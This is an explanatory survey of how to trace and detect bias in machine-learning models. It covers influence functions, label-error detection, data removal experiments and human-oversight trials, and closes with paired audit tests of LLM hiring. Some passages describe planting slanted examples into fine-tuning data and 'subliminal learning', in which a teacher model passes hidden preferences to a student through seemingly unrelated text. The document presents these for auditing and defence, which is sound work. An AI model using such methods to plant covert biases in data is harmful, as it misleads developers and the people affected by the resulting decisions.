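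*How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that imbalances in pre-training data strongly affect a model's behaviour and that the model amplifies them. But training data does not always predict bias so well. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages with grammatical gender. Masculine forms were more common overall in their training data, but the systems did not simply give each term the gender it most often had there. An auditor who relied only on counts of those terms would have predicted many of the translations wrongly.

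### How an influence function works

Deleting a training example and retraining the model measures that example's effect, but doing this for every example in a dataset of a million would require training a million new models. An influence function estimates the effect from the existing model, without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) both give the derivation.

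Let θ be the model's parameters, or weights, and let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits example z. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature, or how quickly each slope changes as the parameters change. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters sharply raises the loss on the rest of the data, so a single example can move them only a little.

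1. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. At the lowest point, the slopes of the average loss are all zero.
2. Now give example z a small extra weight ε. The new lowest point satisfies (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
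4. Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the parameters move by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
5. Multiplying this movement by the gradient for a test case z′ gives the estimated change in the loss on that case:

change in L(z′) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive result means that deleting z would make the model fit the test case worse, so z helped. Some researchers calculate the effect of adding weight instead, which reverses the sign. The auditor can replace the test loss with any other quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters. For a bias audit, the natural choice is the difference between men's and women's average scores. The impact ratio won't work, because it jumps whenever someone crosses the decision threshold.

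Neural networks break several of the assumptions behind this derivation:

- The formula requires training to reach a single lowest point. Developers usually stop earlier, and many different settings of the parameters can fit the data about equally well.
- The curvature must be positive in every direction, or H⁻¹ may not exist or may give meaningless results. In neural networks it is often zero or negative in some directions. Researchers can substitute a better-behaved matrix, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard fixes move the estimate away from the effect of deleting an example.
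- The same data must always produce the same model, whereas real training involves random choices.
- The change must be small enough for a straight-line approximation, which may not be true of deleting a large group.

Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, because for a network with 100 million parameters it has 10 quadrillion entries.

### Deleting a wrong label or correcting it

A small example shows what an auditor can and cannot learn from the formula. Suppose the sales company has records of 100 women, 50 of whom are qualified, but managers recorded 10 of those 50 as unqualified. The model is a single number, θ, the estimated share of women who are qualified. Training on the records gives θ = 40/100, or 0.40.

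Suppose the loss for a woman with recorded outcome y, either 0 or 1, is ½(y − θ)². Its gradient is then θ − y and its Hessian is 1. For a qualified woman recorded as 0, the gradient is 0.40, so the formula predicts that deleting her record would raise the estimate θ by 0.40/100, from 0.40 to 0.404. Correcting her record to 1 would change the gradient to −0.60, a difference of 1, so the predicted rise is 1/100, to 0.41.

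| Change to the records | Actual estimate after retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Delete one wrong record | 0.404 | 0.404 |
| Delete all ten wrong records | 0.444 | 0.440 |
| Correct all ten wrong records | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Deleting the wrong records closes less than half of the gap, because it also removes ten qualified women from the count, leaving 40 qualified women out of 90. Only correcting the records gives the true rate. An auditor who deletes suspicious records, retrains, and still finds a disparity therefore cannot conclude that the labels were right.

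The formula also gives the same score to all 60 women recorded as unqualified, although 50 of those records are correct. A high influence score means that a record strongly affects the result, not that the record is wrong. To identify the 10 wrong records, the auditor needs other information, such as each woman's sales.

### Finding wrong labels with influence scores

Images contain that kind of extra information, because a picture of a nine labelled "four" still looks like a nine. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took 5,842 images of handwritten fours and 5,949 of nines, relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small network on the result. They then calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. A high score meant that the training image had contributed to the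 mistakes.

At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones, or roughly 1,070 real errors and about 40 false alarms. A person checking the flagged images would therefore waste very little time. For one misclassified test image, the ten most harmful training images all had wrong labels.

The result on chest X-rays was weaker. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the X-rays that showed pleural effusion as negative and trained a network with 11 million parameters. Wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but so did many correct labels. In the example they display, only three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. They consider this more than chance would produce, but if 20% of all the labels were wrong, chance alone would produce three or more out of ten about a third of the time. They suggest that the network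 may not have learned the X-rays well, and that they lost information by calculating the Hessian only for its last layer.

Real label bias would probably be harder to find than either of these planted errors. The wrong labels were random, so each one contradicted many correct labels on similar images. If managers underrate nearly all women in the same way, their ratings are consistent and no single rating stands out. The experiment also needs test cases with correct labels. If the same managers supply the test ratings, a model that repeats their bias will appear to be correct, and there will be no errors to trace back to the training data.

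*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) shows that the results of influence functions depend heavily on the test cases. It used them to look for biased labels, including labels that rewarded flattery, in human feedback, the judgments that developers use to train chatbots. They detected the bias better with a test set limited to concise, less flattering answers than with one that included the full range. With a poorly chosen test set, the influence scores may have reflected the length of the answers more than their quality.

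### Changing a few labels for one person

A rejected applicant may care mainly about whether errors in the training data affected her own result. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) presents a method that searches for a counterfactual dataset, a version of the training data with a few labels changed that produces a different prediction for one person. The method ranks the training records by how strongly their labels would affect the prediction for her in a simple linear model, and by how similarly the network processes their data and hers. It then changes the labels of the top-ranked records, retrains the network, and checks whether the prediction has changed.

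On three small datasets, the researchers could try every permitted change of a single label. One change could reverse the prediction for 65 of the 313 people they tested, and the method found 61 of those cases. On four larger datasets, they allowed changes to at most 0.1% of the labels and tested 200 people in each. The method reversed between 9% and 22% of the predictions, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for changing labels at random. Influence functions were far too slow. On a small dataset of students, four versions took from just under an hour to 70 hours per person, while the new method took about four seconds, including retraining.

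A counterfactual dataset shows that a prediction depends on a few labels, but not that those labels are wrong. An applicant could use it to decide which ratings to ask the company to justify. The auditor must keep the random choices in training the same, since retraining a network on identical data can also change some predictions. If the search finds nothing, the labels may still be biased, because when hundreds of ratings share the same bias, correcting a handful may not change anyone's result.

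### Removing the data and retraining

To test influence functions on language models, Sindlinger and colleagues removed from the training text every sentence they could find with a certain property. They then trained one model on the full text and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good influence function should rank them highly.

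They chose four points of English grammar:

- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself"
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative
- the quantifiers that can follow "there are", as in "There are few cars"
- the word order of certain questions

They also tested facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The models used GPT-2's design, an early language model design from OpenAI. For the grammar tests, the researchers trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For most of the fact tests, they used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

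Removing the grammar sentences worked well for the larger models. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell roughly to chance or below on all the grammar points except "there are". Removing facts was much less effective. The researchers took out sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one part if it was fairly rare. On facts that appeared in the data at least ten times, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. With "Warsaw" gone, for instance, the model was more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

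The researchers then compared three approximations of the influence function. GradSim ignores curvature and measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that needs no model. Each method ranked about five million sampled training sentences by how much more each supported the right version of a test sentence than the wrong one, such as "himself" over "herself". The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best influence method in each case.

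| Property | Best influence method | Compared with keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | up to 86% | better |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words like "anymore" | up to 51% | better |
| Reflexives | 30% | far worse (keyword search found 100%) |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | up to 35% | better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | better |

K-FAC was the best of the three on grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was weakest overall. The figures for facts are low but far above chance, because only a tiny fraction of the sentences mention both parts of a given fact. Keyword search does so well on reflexives because every example contains one of a few words, such as "himself". An auditor looking for text with a recognisable vocabulary might do better with a search engine.

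Many of the other sentences in the top ten were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of the partial matches may have helped too. In the removal test, the model trained without the sentences that stated the facts could still answer most of the questions that the full model had got right, so it must have learned something from other text. But 22% were fragments such as a city name and a date, which the researchers attribute to a scaling step in the calculation that gives very short sentences too much weight.

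For reflexives and words like "anymore", the methods also had to contrast a right sentence with a wrong one, because ranking by influence on the right sentence alone was not enough. An auditor can create such a contrast with a paired test, for example by comparing influence on a high score for a man with influence on the same score for an otherwise identical woman.

### How far this applies to social bias

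The grammar results are probably close to the best an auditor could hope for with a stereotype. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that seemed to depend on particular sentences, and software could find most of those sentences. The sources of a belief that nurses are women are harder to isolate, because it can come from millions of passages, most of them unobjectionable. In that respect it resembles the facts, which mostly remained after their most obvious sources were removed.

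Yahia and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing 25 models that other researchers had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text, some with one source removed. Removing Reddit moved the gender score closer to 50% on both of their benchmarks, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Removing any of the sources raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance on one benchmark. No change in the mixture came close to eliminating bias in every category.

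Even these differences may be partly due to chance, since the comparison used one model per mixture. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting points, the overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points and the score for physical appearance by 19.4. One quality filter for the data raised the overall score on the same benchmark by 3.7 points, which is within the range that chance produced in the smaller models.

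Later training can also change a bias without removing it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had models write about imaginary workers whose gender it did not state. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, made the models more likely to describe a worker as a woman across occupations, but the differences between occupations remained. Yahia and colleagues found that transferring internal activity from a model before post-training to the same model afterward, or the reverse, had similar effects on its stereotypes. This suggests that post-training left the original associations largely in place. An auditor tracing a language model's bias may therefore need the data from both post-training and the training that preceded it.

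*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) traced one stereotyped answer from a 3-billion-parameter model back to documents in its pre-training data. A single example can show that the calculation is feasible, but not that removing those documents would change the answer.

Bias planted in a small dataset is easier to find. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 examples slanted against Joe Biden to a set of about 1,000 instructions and answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the combined set. They did the same for abortion. The additions increased negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, on ten test questions each. Their influence method ranked more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top fifth of the training data, compared with 44% for an existing method and 20%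 for random order. An auditor who read that top fifth, about 200 examples, would find about 30 of the 50.

Some examples were subtly slanted, such as a short story in which Biden's childhood hardships leave him with "a certain cynicism". The new method ranked this story in the top tenth, while the older one scored it near zero. But political slant in a few dozen answers is still much more concentrated than a stereotype spread through web text.

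### Chance differences and groups of examples

Influence scores can change from one training run to the next. Panda and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit one. The same image had high influence when it came early and much lower influence when it came later. Across repeated runs, three common methods often picked out different sets of examples as important.

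Averaging over runs helps, but it can hide how much a record's effect varies from run to run. Suppose deleting one record always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in one run in ten and otherwise has no effect. The average effects are equal, but a company that trains its model only once would probably see no benefit from deleting the second record.

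*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In one demonstration, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions much more variable. For a rejected applicant, this approach replaces a yes-or-no answer with a probability. If models trained on the original ratings reject her in 60 runs out of 100, and models trained on corrected ratings reject her in 20, the original ratings have tripled her risk of rejection, but they still might not have determined the outcome in the one run the company used.

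Mlodozeniec and colleagues also partly defend influence functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the formula approximates the effect of giving an example less weight throughout a long training run, even if the loss has no single lowest point. This may explain why the scores are often useful although the original assumptions fail.

A bias usually comes from many records, and their combined effect can be hard to judge from individual scores. The usual method adds up the scores, which gave 0.440 instead of 0.444 in the example of the ten wrong labels. The error can be larger in a neural network. Choi, Heo and colleagues note in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) that a total near zero may mean either that no example matters much or that large opposite effects cancel out. For example, a manager's ratings might seem harmless because he underrated women in one office and overrated them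 in another. Choi and colleagues divide a group into clusters with similar effects and adjust the weight of each cluster. This improved their predictions of the group's effect in tests on three image datasets, though they checked the predictions against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, not against models retrained without the data.

The difference between deleting and correcting records also matters for language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. In four models, they took the 2.5% of post-training examples with the most extreme influence scores. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to encourage or discourage declining changed the models' behaviour reliably, and more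 than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

Influence scores can help a developer decide which training examples to rewrite. But rewriting an answer adds a new example as well as removing the old one, so fixing the behaviour this way does not prove that the original answer caused it. An auditor who needs evidence of cause would still have to show that removing or correcting the data changes the behaviour.

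### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and have it generate sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it outputs the teacher's favourite more often than it did before training.

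A teacher model can also pass a preference to a student model through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased sentences, and a strict filter checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Training on paraphrases of unrelated content raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and training on paraphrases of content that contradicted the teacher's preference raised it by 18.1 points. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points.

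*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of the new training tasks it tried. The student can also acquire a trait that differs from the teacher's. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a preference often spread to similar colours, and that a related preference could increase more than the original one.

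Companies increasingly use language models to write training data, which creates a problem for audits. If a model with a bias against women writes practice interviews for a hiring tool, the tool might acquire the bias even if no interview mentions women. An auditor would not find the bias by reading or searching the text. An influence function might flag the interviews, because it uses gradients rather than the meaning of the text, but the auditor would still see nothing wrong with them.

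These experiments studied preferences for animals and colours, so they don't show whether racial or gender bias spreads this way as easily. The evidence is also mostly limited to teachers and students that start as the same model, with mixed results for other pairs. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping records of which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

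### What outsiders would need

People outside the company that trained a model cannot use most of these methods, because even the simplest search requires the training data, and standard influence functions also require the model's parameters. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) notes that closed commercial datasets have held back research connecting bias to its source.

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider without access to a model's parameters could trace its outputs to its training data by training a substitute model on the same data. This worked fairly well when the substitute belonged to the same family of designs as the original, even if it was a different size. It failed when the substitute came from a different family, even if the researchers also trained it to imitate the original's answers,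 so black-box access did not make up for knowing nothing about the design.

Even untrained networks gave somewhat informative scores if they had the right design. This helps outsiders with little computing power, but it suggests that the scores partly reflect how similar the examples are, not only what a particular model has learned from them. Some saliency maps raise a similar concern because they look much the same after researchers randomise a network's weights.

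Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all the training data, because without it there are no examples to score. They expect disclosure laws to help, and the European Union's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. But a summary cannot show which examples influenced a decision, and a company could not simply publish its hiring records, because they contain personal information. A woman who believes biased ratings led to her rejection would need the ratings, enough detail about the model to train a copy, and some independent evidence of how well the women in the records did their jobs.

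## Trials of whether people can spot bias from an explanation

Few rejected applicants will get such records, so companies and regulators often rely on a person to review each recommendation before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect people from discrimination, and explanations are supposed to make that oversight possible. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the idea that a bias becomes visible when an explanation shows that the system relies on gender, age or a proxy for them. The paper adds that this depends partly on the resources of whoever receives the explanation.

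This safeguard works only if a doctor, judge or caseworker reads the explanation, understands it, realises that the factor it shows should not matter, and overrules the recommendation. Researchers can test this by giving people biased recommendations, some with an explanation and some without.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, two cases had no AI prediction, six had one, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians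 to see a heat map with each AI prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table gives approximate diagnostic accuracy, found by adding the reported changes to the baseline for all the clinicians.

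| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 73% |
| Standard AI | 76% | 77% |
| Biased AI | 62% | 64% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, which Healthcare Dive reported was not a statistically significant difference. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heat maps to make it obvious that the model relied only on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The reported results concern diagnoses, so they do not show how many clinicians noticed the problem and followed the model anyway.

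People also follow wrong advice that comes with no explanation. This tendency is called automation bias, and an explanation has to overcome it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

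Even with an unbiased model, a saliency heat map may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and only to 88.5% when the researchers added a heat map.

### Hiring, lending and parole

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on hiring and lending, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose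 someone who had done well.

One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The explanation, based on LIME, showed a separate grade for every characteristic, so a man could have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs beside hers. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

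Participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men, even though these professionals had both a warning and an explanation that showed the bias. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians. Its influence was modest, since participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded that person two points higher.

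The experiment had no group that saw the recommendations without the grades, so it cannot show whether the explanation reduced the harm or increased it. Participants also had a financial reason to discriminate, because most would have earned more by always following either model.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how far racially biased AI advice shifts hiring choices when it comes without an explanation. In the study, 528 people chose three of five applicants for each job, with four minutes to read the files. Two white applicants and two Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants had similar qualifications, and the fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. For high-status jobs, people without AI advice chose more white than non-white applicants about 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended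 only the non-white applicants.

The applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, which probably made the effect larger. They also had little chance of noticing the bias. The AI recommended two of the four qualified applicants, and two picked at random would be both white or both non-white one time in three. One such shortlist therefore gives a reviewer almost no evidence of bias, however biased the system is.

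One way around this problem is to show reviewers the model's overall record. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this in simulated parole decisions by 48 members of the American public. Everyone decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice plus a chart showing how biased the model supposedly was, against which racial group, and which inputs contributed. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the advice across groups.

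They report that the chart made decisions fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group was judged more accurately. The average gap was smallest with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap measured this way shrinks with more decisions, even for someone with no bias. The last column of the table gives the average gap that chance would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy in all three conditions.

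| Condition | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 decisions, no AI | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| 16 decisions, AI advice | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| 32 decisions, advice and chart | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the calculation suggests that the imbalance could account for the whole improvement. Participants also agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%). They correctly identified which group the chart showed as disadvantaged only 60% of the time.

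### Advice from language models

Language models can explain a recommendation in sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

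Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the model's first choice in 80% of cases with the list, 30.4% with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. Reasoning was therefore no better than the diagnosis alone at stopping radiologists from following wrong advice. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The comparison of wrong answers uses only a handful of cases, and none of them involved a planted bias.

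A citation can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

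### Why people follow bad advice

Some researchers think explanations raise trust whatever their quality. If so, an explanation would make people accept more good advice and more bad advice, as the citations did. An explanation that helped people judge advice would make them accept more of the good and less of the bad. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that, across medical studies, almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), when physicians preferred a model's visible reasoning, they also ranked its final plan as the one they would most rely on in 57.7% of cases.

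Trust cannot fully explain the influence of the AI's recommendations, though. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, the recommendations shifted the choices even of participants who rated them as poor. For high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 points less likely to choose a white majority when the AI favoured only non-white applicants than when they had no advice.

Lack of time, attention or expertise also matters. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure appeared to strengthen the influence of AI advice and that more experienced professionals relied on it less. Some people barely look at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that they did not.

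But expertise does not protect people from every effect of advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people in which a design built around recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they required before making a judgement. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Overall accuracy stayed the same but the kinds of error changed, so a trial that reports only accuracy could miss a shift that harms one group.

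Another possibility is that the display shows the wrong information. A heat map that highlights bone shows which part of the image influenced the prediction, but the clinician still has to infer that bone density indicates age and that age is driving the prediction. In 2024, Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested how the words an explanation highlights affect people's decisions, using a model that predicted occupations from short biographies. People overruled more of the stereotyped recommendations when the highlighted words were plainly associated with gender and irrelevant to the job, but followed more of the stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. This kind of explanation is therefore least useful against proxies such as a career break, which a recruiter may consider relevant to the job.

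Jabbour's trial cannot separate these explanations, because it did not vary the clinicians' time or training, or compare heat maps with another display. The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that a clearer display is not always enough. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that one reason is that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. Reviewers may therefore notice bias but believe that someone else is responsible for overruling it.

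### When explanations or training helped

Explanations work better when people can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), members of the public interpreted radiology reports. On tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer moved them towards the right one. They could compare the explanation with the report. A recruiter who sees a low score for a woman cannot make such a comparison, because the file does not show what score a man with the same record would have received.

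Other successful trials are weaker evidence that people can spot bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice in the trial was correct, so blind trust would have produced the same result.

Training and warnings have had some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias in a fictitious diagnosis task. Wilson and colleagues had some participants start with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first raised the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic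 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites other work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they are also trained in how AI works. None of this establishes that training would help a clinician recognise a biased heat map.

Another option is to ask people to decide before they see the recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. It also leaves a record of what they would have decided alone, which an auditor could compare with the final decisions for each group.

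A system could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Their treatment decisions were 62% accurate when the system withheld inaccurate predictions and 55% accurate when it showed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Withholding predictions led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment. In practice, the system would have to identify its own errors, which is hard if the outcomes used to check it contain the same label bias as the training data.

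### Perceived fairness

Many studies of explanations and fairness never test whether anyone detects a bias. Daish and colleagues point out that these studies usually ask people how fair the system seems, in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. In 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed about 160 online workers explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. Some styles of explanation seemed inherently less fair to the workers, while others increased their confidence in the model's fairness. The workers' existing views about algorithms also affected their reactions.

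Feeling fairly treated has value in itself, since a rejected applicant may reasonably want to know why she was rejected. But a counterfactual explanation, such as "you needed two more years of experience", can make her feel fairly treated while hiding a bias. A company could also improve its fairness ratings by rewriting its explanations without changing any decisions.

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists rated three kinds of AI output as about equally helpful, although the radiologists' accuracy differed considerably depending on which kind they saw. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations changed how fair people thought the system was, and that these views were related to how often people followed its recommendations. The explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. People who rate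 a system as fair may therefore scrutinize it less.

### From vignettes to practice

Almost all of these results come from invented or simplified tasks. Vignettes let researchers control the bias and know the right answer, but they leave out much of what happens at work. A clinician can normally order another test, ask a colleague or examine the patient again, and knows that a mistake could cause harm. This might make people more careful in practice than in an online survey, though heavy workloads and months of using a tool that is usually right could have the opposite effect.

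The error rate in an experiment is also artificial. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and readers might respond differently to a tool that rarely fails. In real work, people may never learn which recommendations were wrong. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's.

One trial in real clinics found less influence than the vignettes would suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. But the chatbot had no planted bias, and the notes could be similar overall even if physicians treated one group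 of patients differently.

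## Tests of systems from the outside

An auditor can submit the same file twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the scores, rather than rely on what a reviewer notices in a single file. Researchers used this kind of paired test on employers long before they used it on software.

### From fictitious résumés to automated tests

For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively white names and others under distinctively Black ones. The white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a much larger version published in 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

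Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the same design to language models. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model saw every applicant separately and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

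Only pairs with two different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted just the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and just the applicant with the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. This is what makes paired tests economical. If d is the share of pairs with different answers and g is the gap, the number of pairs needed for 5% significance and 80% power is about

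n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

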